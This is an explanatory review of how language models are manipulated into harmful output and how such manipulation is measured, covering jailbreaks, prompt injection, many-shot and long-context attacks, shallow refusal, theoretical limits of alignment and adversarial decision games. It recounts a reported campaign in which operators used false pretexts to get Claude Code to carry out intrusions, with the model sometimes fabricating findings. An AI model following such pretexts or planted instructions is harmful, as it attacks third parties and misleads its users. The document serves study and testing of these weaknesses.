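# Manipulating adaptable language models into harmful output: causes, tests and defences

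## What it means to manipulate a model that adapts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, as do agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. These systems adjust their behaviour to the instructions, examples and feedback in their input, without retraining. This adaptability lets one model do many jobs, but it also gives some control to anyone who can add text to the input. Manipulating a model means supplying input chosen to make it act against the rules of its operator (the company or person running it) or against the interest of its user.

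Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation from September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few decision points, such as approving the move from surveying a network to breaking into it.

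Anthropic trains Claude to refuse work like this, so the operators had to get past that training. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, and they presented the work as routine technical tasks. In Anthropic's shorter summary, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both accounts the operators lied about identity and purpose, and neither mentions tampering with the model itself. A real security firm might well have made many of the same requests, and Claude had little beyond the conversation to tell the two apart.

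The account comes from one company describing its own product, and the 80 to 90 percent figure is an inference from the timing and volume of requests. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. But it is fairly certain that people used a false story to get help from a model trained to refuse, which is the central fact for anyone testing a model.

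### How a chat model learns to comply and to refuse

Most developers keep the details of training private. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing one of its model families, including the data.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, code, academic papers and similar material. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because both patterns occur in the documents it learned from.

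Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model learns to follow instructions by training on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next token. One version of Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.27 million such examples. In preference tuning, which comes next, the model is given a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and training shifts it towards the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a checking program or a second model scores them.

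Developers train models to refuse in the same way, by including prompts that ask for things they want withheld and example responses that decline. These prompts can be a small share of the training data. In the published list of fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, three safety datasets supply 89,642 of 2,268,468 prompts, or about 4 percent. Safety prompts make up about 6 percent of the preference data, and the reinforcement learning data covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Commercial developers may use different proportions, but in Olmo 3, at least, refusing is one of many learned habits, stored in the same weights as the habit of doing what the prompt asks.

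The examples can also conflict with each other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), an audit of the Olmo 3 data, found several samples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and worse results on standard safety tests after preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at that stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 on their own safety average, so the effect probably depends on the model and the test.

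Not every developer still trains models simply to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. The older approach relies on the model to judge the user's intent from the request, and the GTG-1002 operators lied about their intent. The newer training penalises harmful output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever safe help the model can give.

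This kind of training ends before the user sends a prompt. The model can still pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a shop shows a model four customer complaints, each followed by a department code invented that morning. The model will usually give a fifth complaint a sensible code, although no such code appeared in its training data. It will not be able to do this in a new session without the examples.

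In-context learning applies to a model's situation as well as to codes. A paragraph at the top of the prompt can set the model's role, the user's supposed job, the purpose of the work and the standard for a good answer, and the model's later output will tend to fit that description. Instruction tuning makes the model generally inclined to comply, and the context determines what it complies with, for whom and on what terms. A false statement about any of these enters the model's computation just as a true one does. Refusal training is meant to work in any context, but it competes with everything that taught the model to comply.

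### Forbidden content, steered decisions and planted instructions

Security researchers group several different failures under manipulation, and a defence against one may do nothing for another.

In the most studied form of manipulation, usually called jailbreaking, someone, normally the user, gets the model to write material that its developer trained it to withhold. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, counts 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712 papers, compared with 472 mentions of prompt injection in 192 papers.

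An attacker can steer a model's decision without the model producing any forbidden text. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another. In one scenario, the defender (the model under attack) has to rate vendors, and the attacker wins if a particular vendor scores 70 or more. In another, the defender rules on a research paper, and in one recorded run it accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score contained in the authors' reply. A vendor rating of 70 is an ordinary output that counts as a failure only because the evidence did not support it, so a filter that scans for dangerous words would not catch it.

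Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions planted in material it was only supposed to process. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The victim is the user, and the attacker never accesses the recruiter's system. David C attributes the problem to language models receiving commands and data as one sequence of tokens with no built-in boundary between them, whereas a database can keep the two strictly apart.

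These failures overlap. The recruiter's model obeys a planted instruction and so makes a steered decision. The forged reviewer's score also arrives inside a document, but it works more as a false fact than as a command. Forbidden content and steered decisions are faults in the model's output, while prompt injection is a route of attack, so a test report should record both the fault and the route. GTG-1002 is hard to classify this way. The operators dealt with Claude directly, which rules out prompt injection, and Anthropic calls the deception jailbreaking, but most of the harm came from actions on other people's networks and less from forbidden text.

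Other research uses "manipulation" for the opposite case, in which the model manipulates people or other models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines it as influencing a target by distorting, withholding or arranging information so as to undermine an informed decision. In one of its tests, a model plays the seller of a defective product and a scripted buyer asks it factual questions. The paper ranks six models by how manipulative they were on each task and finds almost no agreement between the rankings across tasks (an average rank correlation of 0.055). A model's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another, and a still poorer guide to how easily an outsider could mislead it.

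### What can change while an attack is under way

A setting is dynamic when something that affects the outcome changes during the interaction. The attacker's next message, the feedback from the environment and the defender's memory commonly change.

In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, each "battle" between an attacking model and a defending model runs for up to 15 rounds. In every round, the attacker receives its goal and the results of its earlier tries, then writes a new input. This input goes to the harness, the software around the models that builds prompts, keeps memory and reads outputs. The harness places the input into the scenario and passes it to the defender. A program then checks the defender's reply against a fixed rule, such as whether it contains a secret code. The battle ends the first time the attacker succeeds.

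By default, only the attacker has access to earlier rounds. Each round opens a fresh session in which the defender sees only its role, its task and the latest input, as if a user had closed the chat after a refusal and started a new one. In a persistent session, the defender also sees the earlier exchanges, which can help it because a series of odd requests is a warning sign. In a small controlled comparison, giving the defender a memory made the attacker less successful. The right setting for a test depends on the product. A public chatbot that lets anyone start over needs testing with fresh sessions, however well it performs in long conversations.

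The defenders in this benchmark's main evaluation have no tools, so the only feedback is their replies and the checking program's result. Agents in use get much more feedback. In the GTG-1002 operation, for example, what Claude found on a network determined which requests it received next. A benchmark without tools cannot show how a model behaves when each action changes the situation it has to judge.

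### Fixed lists and attackers that learn

The simplest way to test a model is with a static attack set, a fixed list of attack inputs collected before the test. Every model faces the same inputs, anyone can rerun the test, and the cost is low. But the test only measures resistance to attacks that people had already found, most of them against other models. Developers may also have trained on a published list, deliberately or not, in which case a low rate of successful attacks may reflect little more than that training.

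An adaptive attacker changes its next attempt based on earlier replies or on what it knows about the defence. Jain and colleagues tested how much adapting helps in three of their scenarios. An attacking model that was shown its own earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. The same kind of attacker, with the same 15 attempts but without that history, won none. Here the attacker is learning in context, since nothing about the model changed except the text in its prompt. The samples are small and the scenarios few, but a difference of 13 wins to none is unlikely to be due to luck.

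Defences that look solid against a fixed list of attacks can look much weaker against an attacker that adapts. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that held a fixed attack's success rate close to zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. The paper also proposes a defence that learns from attacks, so its case is stronger if fixed defences do badly. Even so, its argument that an attacker learns from each failure while a fixed defence learns nothing is hard to fault.

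Adaptive tests are also limited by the skill of the attacker. When the attacker is itself a language model, it may refuse to try methods that would have worked, so a low attack success rate may be due to a weak attacker rather than a strong defender.

### Attack success rate and attack budget

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that meet a stated success criterion within a stated number of attempts. A judge (a program, a model or a person) decides whether each output meets the criterion. The attack budget limits the attempts, conversation turns, time or money an attacker may use on one target.

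Suppose a tester picks 20 targets, all harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, and allows ten attempts at each. The model complies with three of them, so the success rate per target is 15 percent. The success rate per attempt is less than 2 percent, because only three attempts worked out of as many as 200 (somewhat fewer if the tester stops at the first success on each target). The first rate estimates how often a person with ten tries will get what they want, and the second estimates how often a single try works.

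Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term itself misleads, because an attack success rate normally counts the goals an attacker achieved and not the attacks that succeeded. They also show how much the budget matters. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of working, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

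1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten independent attempts and 63 percent in a hundred. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, since the model doesn't become weaker between them.

Real attacks rarely fit the formula exactly. An adaptive attacker's later attempts build on earlier ones, so *p* may rise during the attack. Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. The 15 percent in the example could come from 20 requests that are all slightly vulnerable, or from three that break easily and 17 that never will. In the first case, more attempts would break more requests. A tester should keep the results for each target, because only they can distinguish these cases.

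*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that jailbreak success varies with the number of attempts allowed, the judge, the defences in place and the threat model (the assumptions about who is attacking and what they can see and do). It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, someone hoping for a low success rate can stop early, and someone promoting a new attack can keep going until the rate looks impressive.

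## Why models that adapt well can still be manipulated

A coding agent adapts well when it runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault. This skill may not help it resist someone who is trying to mislead it, because structured tasks like this give honest feedback about a fixed goal, whereas an attacker can fake the feedback and disguise the goal. Training also rewards models for following their context, and nothing in the text reliably marks who wrote it. If all of this is right, a model could get much better at structured tasks without getting any harder to manipulate.

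Most of the tasks that developers use in training give honest feedback. When a program fails a software test, for example, the program really is wrong, and nobody gains by faking the result. In a manipulation attempt, the attacker may have written the "error message". Researchers can test this difference with bandit games, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts and an adversary may control those payouts. Structured tasks don't directly teach a model to resist manipulation, but some of what they do teach, such as working out what a request is for, might still help.

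Training also rewards models for following the context, though it rewards refusal too. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, attributes the success of attacks based on persuasion and framing to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. This is an explanation after the fact, so it needs support from experiments that vary the instructions and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

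Chat software inserts markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages and the model's replies, but these markers show which channel the text came through and reveal little about who wrote it. The people behind GTG-1002 wrote in the user's channel and lied about their employer, and anyone could have written a document that a user pastes into a message. The markers are also just more input to the model, so experiments are needed to show how much weight a model gives them, which may differ between models.

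### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request for which these aims favour different answers. Generalisation is mismatched because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

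The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety testing. When the researchers asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of the requests and Claude with none. When they tried 28 different attacks on each request, at least one worked for every request on every model. The paper calls this an adaptive attack, although it is better understood as 28 varied attempts, since none used the results of earlier ones. On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, their three best methods together succeeded on 96 percent with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

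Comparisons in which researchers changed one part of an attack are better evidence of why it worked than high success rates alone. One method added harmless-looking instructions that conflicted with giving a normal refusal, and it worked on 25 percent of the requests to GPT-4. When the researchers reversed those instructions, it worked on none. This is the result to expect if competing objectives made the attack work, since its success depended on what the instructions asked for, not simply on their presence.

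Claude's results seem to support mismatched generalisation as a cause. It refused under every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still succeeded. The training seems to have taught it to refuse one family of requests without giving it a general ability to recognise harmful ones. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or the weights, though, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. The two causes also overlap, because an attack in an unfamiliar format works only if the model follows instructions written in that format.

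All three models are now obsolete, and the success rates are not evidence about current ones. The explanation has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation and attributes it to safety training that uses relatively little data and fits the patterns in that data too closely. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still insufficiently understood.

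Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found some direct evidence of gaps in safety training data. They read 500 samples from a large public collection of human preferences used for this training, and none resembled a translation task. A model trained on such data would have no practice in deciding whether to translate something dangerous.

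Safety data may also consist mostly of short, single exchanges, which would give a model little practice in refusing at the end of a long conversation. This is a plausible partial explanation for why long inputs make models easier to manipulate, but developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check. Even the published counts for Olmo 3 do not show which situations its safety prompts cover.

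### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models from Meta and Google. When the trained chat models were given 330 harmful instructions, about 96 percent of Llama 2's responses and 97 percent of Gemma's began with one of a few stock refusal phrases.

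The researchers then gave the base models, which had received no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The Llama 2 base model produced harmful output for 68.6 percent of the instructions without those words and 2.1 percent with the most effective opening. For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise for being unable to help seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

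To find out whether training had done this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same 330 instructions and compared the chat model with its base model at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions *P* and *Q* is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *x*. The result is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. In both families, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models were little more likely than the base models to stop, and their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

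Training helps explain why a model that has begun a harmful response tends to continue it. People who write example responses don't normally start explaining something dangerous and then refuse, so the fine-tuning data contains few such reversals. Reinforcement learning doesn't add many, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a response that goes wrong later, so there are almost no such responses to correct.

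Later work partly supports this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard preference tuning and a method that presents the training material in stages suppress unsafe tokens in 200 harmful responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one across three models. Standard training therefore has a weak effect past the opening, and a different training method can strengthen it. The test responses came from the same distribution as the training data, so it is unclear how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

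*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal state partway through a harmful answer. The signal that the content is harmful is faint at the answer's own tokens. But when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a simple classifier can read the signal clearly from the model's state at that marker, and the signal gets clearer the longer the answer has run. The model has evidently computed something about the harm, but this doesn't stop the output. Weak refusal late in a response may therefore be due less to a failure to detect harmful text than to a failure to act on that detection.

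### Many examples and long contexts

In-context learning is the most direct link between adaptability and manipulation. If four labelled complaints can teach a model a new set of department codes, a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests might teach it to comply with the next one. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack, known as many-shot jailbreaking. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that attack success follows a power law in the number of harmful examples. This means that each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the effect by the same factor, so the effect grows steadily rather than appearing suddenly at some threshold.

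Later researchers have tried to explain this effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request. They recorded the internal states of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and reduced them to two dimensions to plot them. With one example, a model's state lay among those it produces for harmful requests. The state moved step by step as they added examples, and with 16 it lay among those for harmless requests.

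Chen and colleagues interpret this movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example changes the weights slightly to make its answer more probable. They argue that examples in the prompt have roughly the same effect on the model's internal state, without changing the stored weights. This argument relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. Their formula also averages the shift over the examples, so adding more examples of the same kind would not move the state further unless the step size grew. The measured drift is good evidence that the examples change how the model represents the request, but the claim that this amounts to fine-tuning is less secure.

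In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) present evidence that in-context learning doesn't fully explain why these attacks work. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of input length, they filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. They also varied the topic and harmfulness of the material. Context length mattered more than content, and harmful examples were not consistently more effective than harmless ones.

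Success also peaked at a fairly short input length, fell as the researchers added more examples, and rose again near the longest inputs. If the models were simply learning to comply from the examples, more examples should have helped throughout, and harmless ones should have helped much less.

However, these comparisons kept a hostile instruction at the start of every prompt. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted at most prompt lengths and weakened mainly near the maximum. A long context may weaken a model's resistance to an instruction it would otherwise reject, in which case the examples need not teach it anything. Both accounts could be right for different inputs, since the drift in Chen's experiment appeared with 16 examples or fewer and Kim's clearest effects came with very long inputs. Either way, a model that refuses a harmful request in a short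 prompt may not refuse it in a long one, so a test should include prompts as long as the product accepts.

### Following the task and ignoring the content

The attacks described so far make a harmful request seem acceptable. Chu and colleagues studied acceptable requests that come with harmful material. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a document that contains extremist propaganda. Translation is an ordinary task, but in this case it produces harmful text.

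The researchers used an uncensored model to write 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. They combined each passage with nine harmless tasks. Translating, polishing and summarising the passage depend mainly on the supplied text. Extending it, explaining it and turning it into a story also draw on the model's own knowledge. The other three tasks, which involve writing posts on the passage's topic or spreading its message, were meant to rely mainly on that knowledge. Nine models each produced 12,213 responses, which an automated moderation tool from OpenAI classified as harmful or not.

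The main metric is the average number of tasks per passage, out of nine, that led to a harmful response. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 3.195, so on average just over a third of the tasks produced harmful output. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.178.

| Model | Average number of tasks, out of nine, with a harmful response |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 | 3.942 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 |
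| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 |
| Llama 2 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.178 |

The Llama 3 figure may be too low. The paper also reports that an average of 4.3 percent of Llama 3's responses per task were harmful, which over nine tasks would give a score of about 0.39, still far below GPT-5.2, whose two figures agree. The judge is a larger source of uncertainty. On 600 human-labelled responses, the better automated tools matched the human labels roughly 80 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

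Models were much more likely to carry harmful content over from the input than to write it themselves. Averaged over the nine models, translation produced a harmful response for 51.2 percent of passages, compared with 7.1 percent for writing a new post on the same topic. In a separate experiment, four of six models produced harmful posts more often when they were restricted to the supplied material than when they could also use knowledge acquired in training. Safety training seems to have restrained the content that models generate from that knowledge more than the content they carry over from the input.

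The most useful evidence for explaining the failure comes from an experiment in which researchers told six older models to check 94 hateful passages for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated every passage without this instruction, but its harmful responses fell to 27.7 percent with it. The rates for the other five models fell below 5 percent. These models could detect that the content was harmful, but did not use that ability when simply asked to translate. This fits with the evidence from *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model can detect harm internally while continuing to write. The experiment did not include the newest models, so it cannot explain GPT-5.2's score.

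Some of these responses may not be failures. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public. But content moderators, journalists and courts also need translations of hateful or violent text, and a user who supplies a passage already has it. A developer might reasonably permit the translation, and a higher score would then reflect a policy rather than a defect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its passages didn't indicate who wanted the translation or why.

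It does establish that judging the task and judging the content are different skills. In prompt injection, a related failure, the model obeys the supplied material, whereas here the model only failed to question it.

### How context can shift the odds

These explanations all concern particular weaknesses in how developers train models. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. The core of their argument needs only Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

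Suppose a model's output is a mixture of two sources of text. One behaves well and the other badly. The model gives the bad source a small weight *α*, so the probability of any text is

*P*(text) = *α* · *P*bad(text) + (1 − *α*) · *P*good(text)

Before anyone types a prompt, the odds of bad behaviour to good are *α* / (1 − *α*). A prompt changes these odds because it is evidence about which source is active. If the bad source is twice as likely as the good one to produce a certain sentence, reading that sentence doubles the odds. In general,

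odds after the prompt = *α* / (1 − *α*) × *P*bad(prompt) / *P*good(prompt)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each sentence then adds its own amount to the log-odds, and if that amount averages *β*, the log-odds after *n* sentences are about

log [*α* / (1 − *α*)] + *nβ*

The two behaviours are equally likely when this reaches zero, which takes about log(1/*α*) / *β* sentences if *α* is small.

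As an invented example, suppose the prior odds of the bad behaviour are one in a million and each sentence from the attacker adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and 13.8 / 0.5 is 27.6, so 28 sentences bring the odds to about even. Ten more would make the bad behaviour over a hundred times as likely as the good. Now suppose better training cuts the prior odds to one in a billion, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so the attacker needs 42 sentences, only 14 more than before.

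The formal theorem adds a margin of error and a way to measure behaviour. It scores each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and assumes that the bad source averages no better than some negative score *γ* after any prompt. Then for any small margin *ε*, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below *γ* + *ε*, with a length in sentences of

(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

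*β* is a lower limit on the KL divergence between the two sources, the same measure that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with base models. The divergence measures how much more likely, on average, a sentence from the bad source is under that source than under the other. The theorem requires the divergence to stay above *β* however long the text becomes.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. Safety instructions at the start of the prompt increase the length of text the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. If a system generates several answers and picks the least harmful, the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. With the invented numbers above, the attacker would need about nine more sentences if the system chose from 100 answers.

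Conversation helps the defender more, because a refusal is text typical of the good source and, once in the context, shifts the odds back toward that source. This may be one reason the attacker did worse against a defender with memory in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may not describe real models. Anyone can describe a model as a mixture by dividing its training text into better and worse sources. It is harder to show that the trained model contains a source that stays bad after any prompt and remains distinct from the good one. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a model, so they instead compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly.

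In that experiment, prompts of about three sentences were enough to shift the chat model's behaviour, which roughly agreed with the theory. But the behaviours tested were a disagreeable personality and hostility to immigration, attitudes that show in a single sentence. The experiment doesn't show that such prompts can get a model to give a long, accurate answer on a dangerous subject, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it either, because it covers only the next sentence. The paper notes that longer outputs would need a different behaviour score and different values of *α* and *β*.

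The result depends most on the assumption that each sentence produces the same shift. If each sentence added only half as much as the one before, starting at 0.5, the total could never exceed 1, and prior odds of one in a million would never become even. The paper shows that its result can still hold if the shift shrinks more slowly than this. Real models might follow either pattern, depending on the behaviour and on their training. If a model came to treat a long series of suspicious sentences as a sign of attack, the odds could even move the other way. Kim's finding that success fell over part of the range is also hard to reconcile with a constant shift.

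Finally, a model's context limit could in principle rule out the prompt guaranteed by the theorem, and Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length as a possible safeguard. This would not help in the example, because 42 sentences fit easily into any current model's context. It would help only if training made *α* extremely small or kept *β* close to zero. But training may increase *β*, which was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one in the paper's experiments. The researchers conjecture that safety training makes the bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct.

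The theorem therefore does not prove that every current model will misbehave if given a long enough prompt. Its more dependable lesson is that a low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use estimates only the prior odds of that behaviour, and an attacker who can choose the context can shift the odds. The theorem also covers only the model, and software outside it can still block an action after the odds have shifted.

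### Are more capable models harder to manipulate?

Wei and colleagues thought that greater scale would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because every new ability gives attackers another form for their requests that safety training has to cover. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from harmful requests in one unusual format only because it mostly failed to understand them, while GPT-4 understood the format and answered some of the harmful requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

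Panfilov and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence for the opposite view. They had language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers were open models that the researchers had further trained not to refuse, so that unwillingness to attack would not affect the results. Each attacker used methods that imitate human persuasion and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. For each pairing, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

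As a measure of general ability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice examination covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and for most of the targets, more capable models were also harder to attack. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. What mattered was the difference between them, which the paper defines using log-odds:

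gap = log [*a* / (1 − *a*)] − log [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

Here *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, both written as fractions. The paper's median trend across targets then gives

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31 percent. An attacker that scores 62 percent would succeed about 5 percent of the time against a target that scores 85 percent. With the scores reversed, the attacker would succeed about 80 percent of the time.

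These figures suggest that a more capable model is harder to manipulate if the attacker's capability stays the same. This advantage disappears if the attacker can use an equally capable model. The release of a stronger open model can also make an unchanged system easier to attack, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their deployed systems after such a release.

They also predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a human attacker as a system that scores 89.8 percent on the same examination. On the median trend, such an attacker would succeed about 31 percent of the time against a target with the same score and 11 percent against one that scores 95. This forecast relies heavily on examination scores. People share discoveries and reuse successful approaches on new targets, neither of which the experiment modelled. Near the top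 of the scale, a few wrong or ambiguous exam questions could also change the estimated gap considerably.

Four early Llama models were exceptions to the trend, with much more resistance than expected from their ability. The researchers suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily in general, including some harmless requests, and that Meta may have trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on attacks. That Llama 3 model was also the safest in the study by Chu and colleagues, and a Llama 2 model came second. Relatively weak models did very well in both studies, probably because of how Meta trained them. General ability is at most one influence on resistance, and a developer's choices can outweigh it.

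In more recent comparisons, too, more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, but Chu and colleagues measured harmful output in more of its tasks (3.195 against 1.905). They also found that, among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the better performers were riskier. Kim and colleagues report that larger models were more vulnerable to some of their long-context attacks, and they see a trade-off between capability and safety.

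The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In Panfilov's experiment, an attacker has to persuade the target, and a more capable target may be better at recognising the manipulation. In Chu's experiment, the model completes or declines a plain request with no attempt at persuasion, so there is no deception to recognise. Kim's experiment tests how well a model keeps refusing when the input is very long, which an examination of short questions does not measure.

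Attack success also depends on both a model's willingness to give a harmful answer and its ability to write one. In work on a family of jailbreaks that Panfilov and colleagues review, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that highly capable models refused more consistently, while weaker models often agreed but produced nothing useful. If a judge counts only harmful answers that are useful, making a weak model more capable can raise its attack success rate even if it refuses just as often. A test that records refusals and failed answers separately can detect this.

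Panfilov and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that giving a defending model more computation to reason before answering reduced attack success. A model's resistance may therefore depend on how long it reasons in a given product, as well as on which model it is. Panfilov and colleagues also cite Howe and colleagues (2025), who concluded that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders gain from spending it on training against attacks.

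More capable models seem harder to talk into harmful output when the attacker is weaker than they are. There is no good evidence that their capability protects them equally well against long contexts or harmful material inside ordinary tasks, and some evidence that it does not. The models Panfilov tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. These newer models need separate tests, against attackers at least as capable as the ones they will face in use.

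## Testing decisions in games with an adversary

Manipulated decisions are hard to measure in everyday use because people can disagree about what the right decision was. Simple games avoid this problem because the researcher knows every payoff and picks in advance the choice that the attacker wants. The researcher then counts how often the model makes that choice, first with ordinary feedback and then with feedback that an adversary controls. The model doesn't have to write anything forbidden, so refusal training has little effect in most of these games.

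*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It adapted a method that *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) developed for steering people.

### Training an adversary for one player

In the main game, a two-armed bandit, the model plays a space explorer. On each of 100 trials, it visits Planet X or Planet Y and finds either gold or nothing. Each prompt lists the earlier visits and their results, so any learning about the planets happens in context.

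Zhang and colleagues first recorded how each model played when nobody was trying to steer it. Each planet gave a reward at random 25 percent of the time. GPT-4 played 100 games and the other three models played 200 each.

They then trained a small neural network on these records to predict a model's next choice. After every trial, the network takes in the latest choice and its result, updates an internal summary of the game so far, and gives a probability for each planet. In the version by Dezfouli and colleagues, training minimises

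*L* = −Σ log *π*(*a*)

where *a* is the choice the player actually made on a trial and *π*(*a*) is the probability the network had given it. The sum runs over all trials and players. The loss is low when the network gave high probabilities to the choices that players went on to make.

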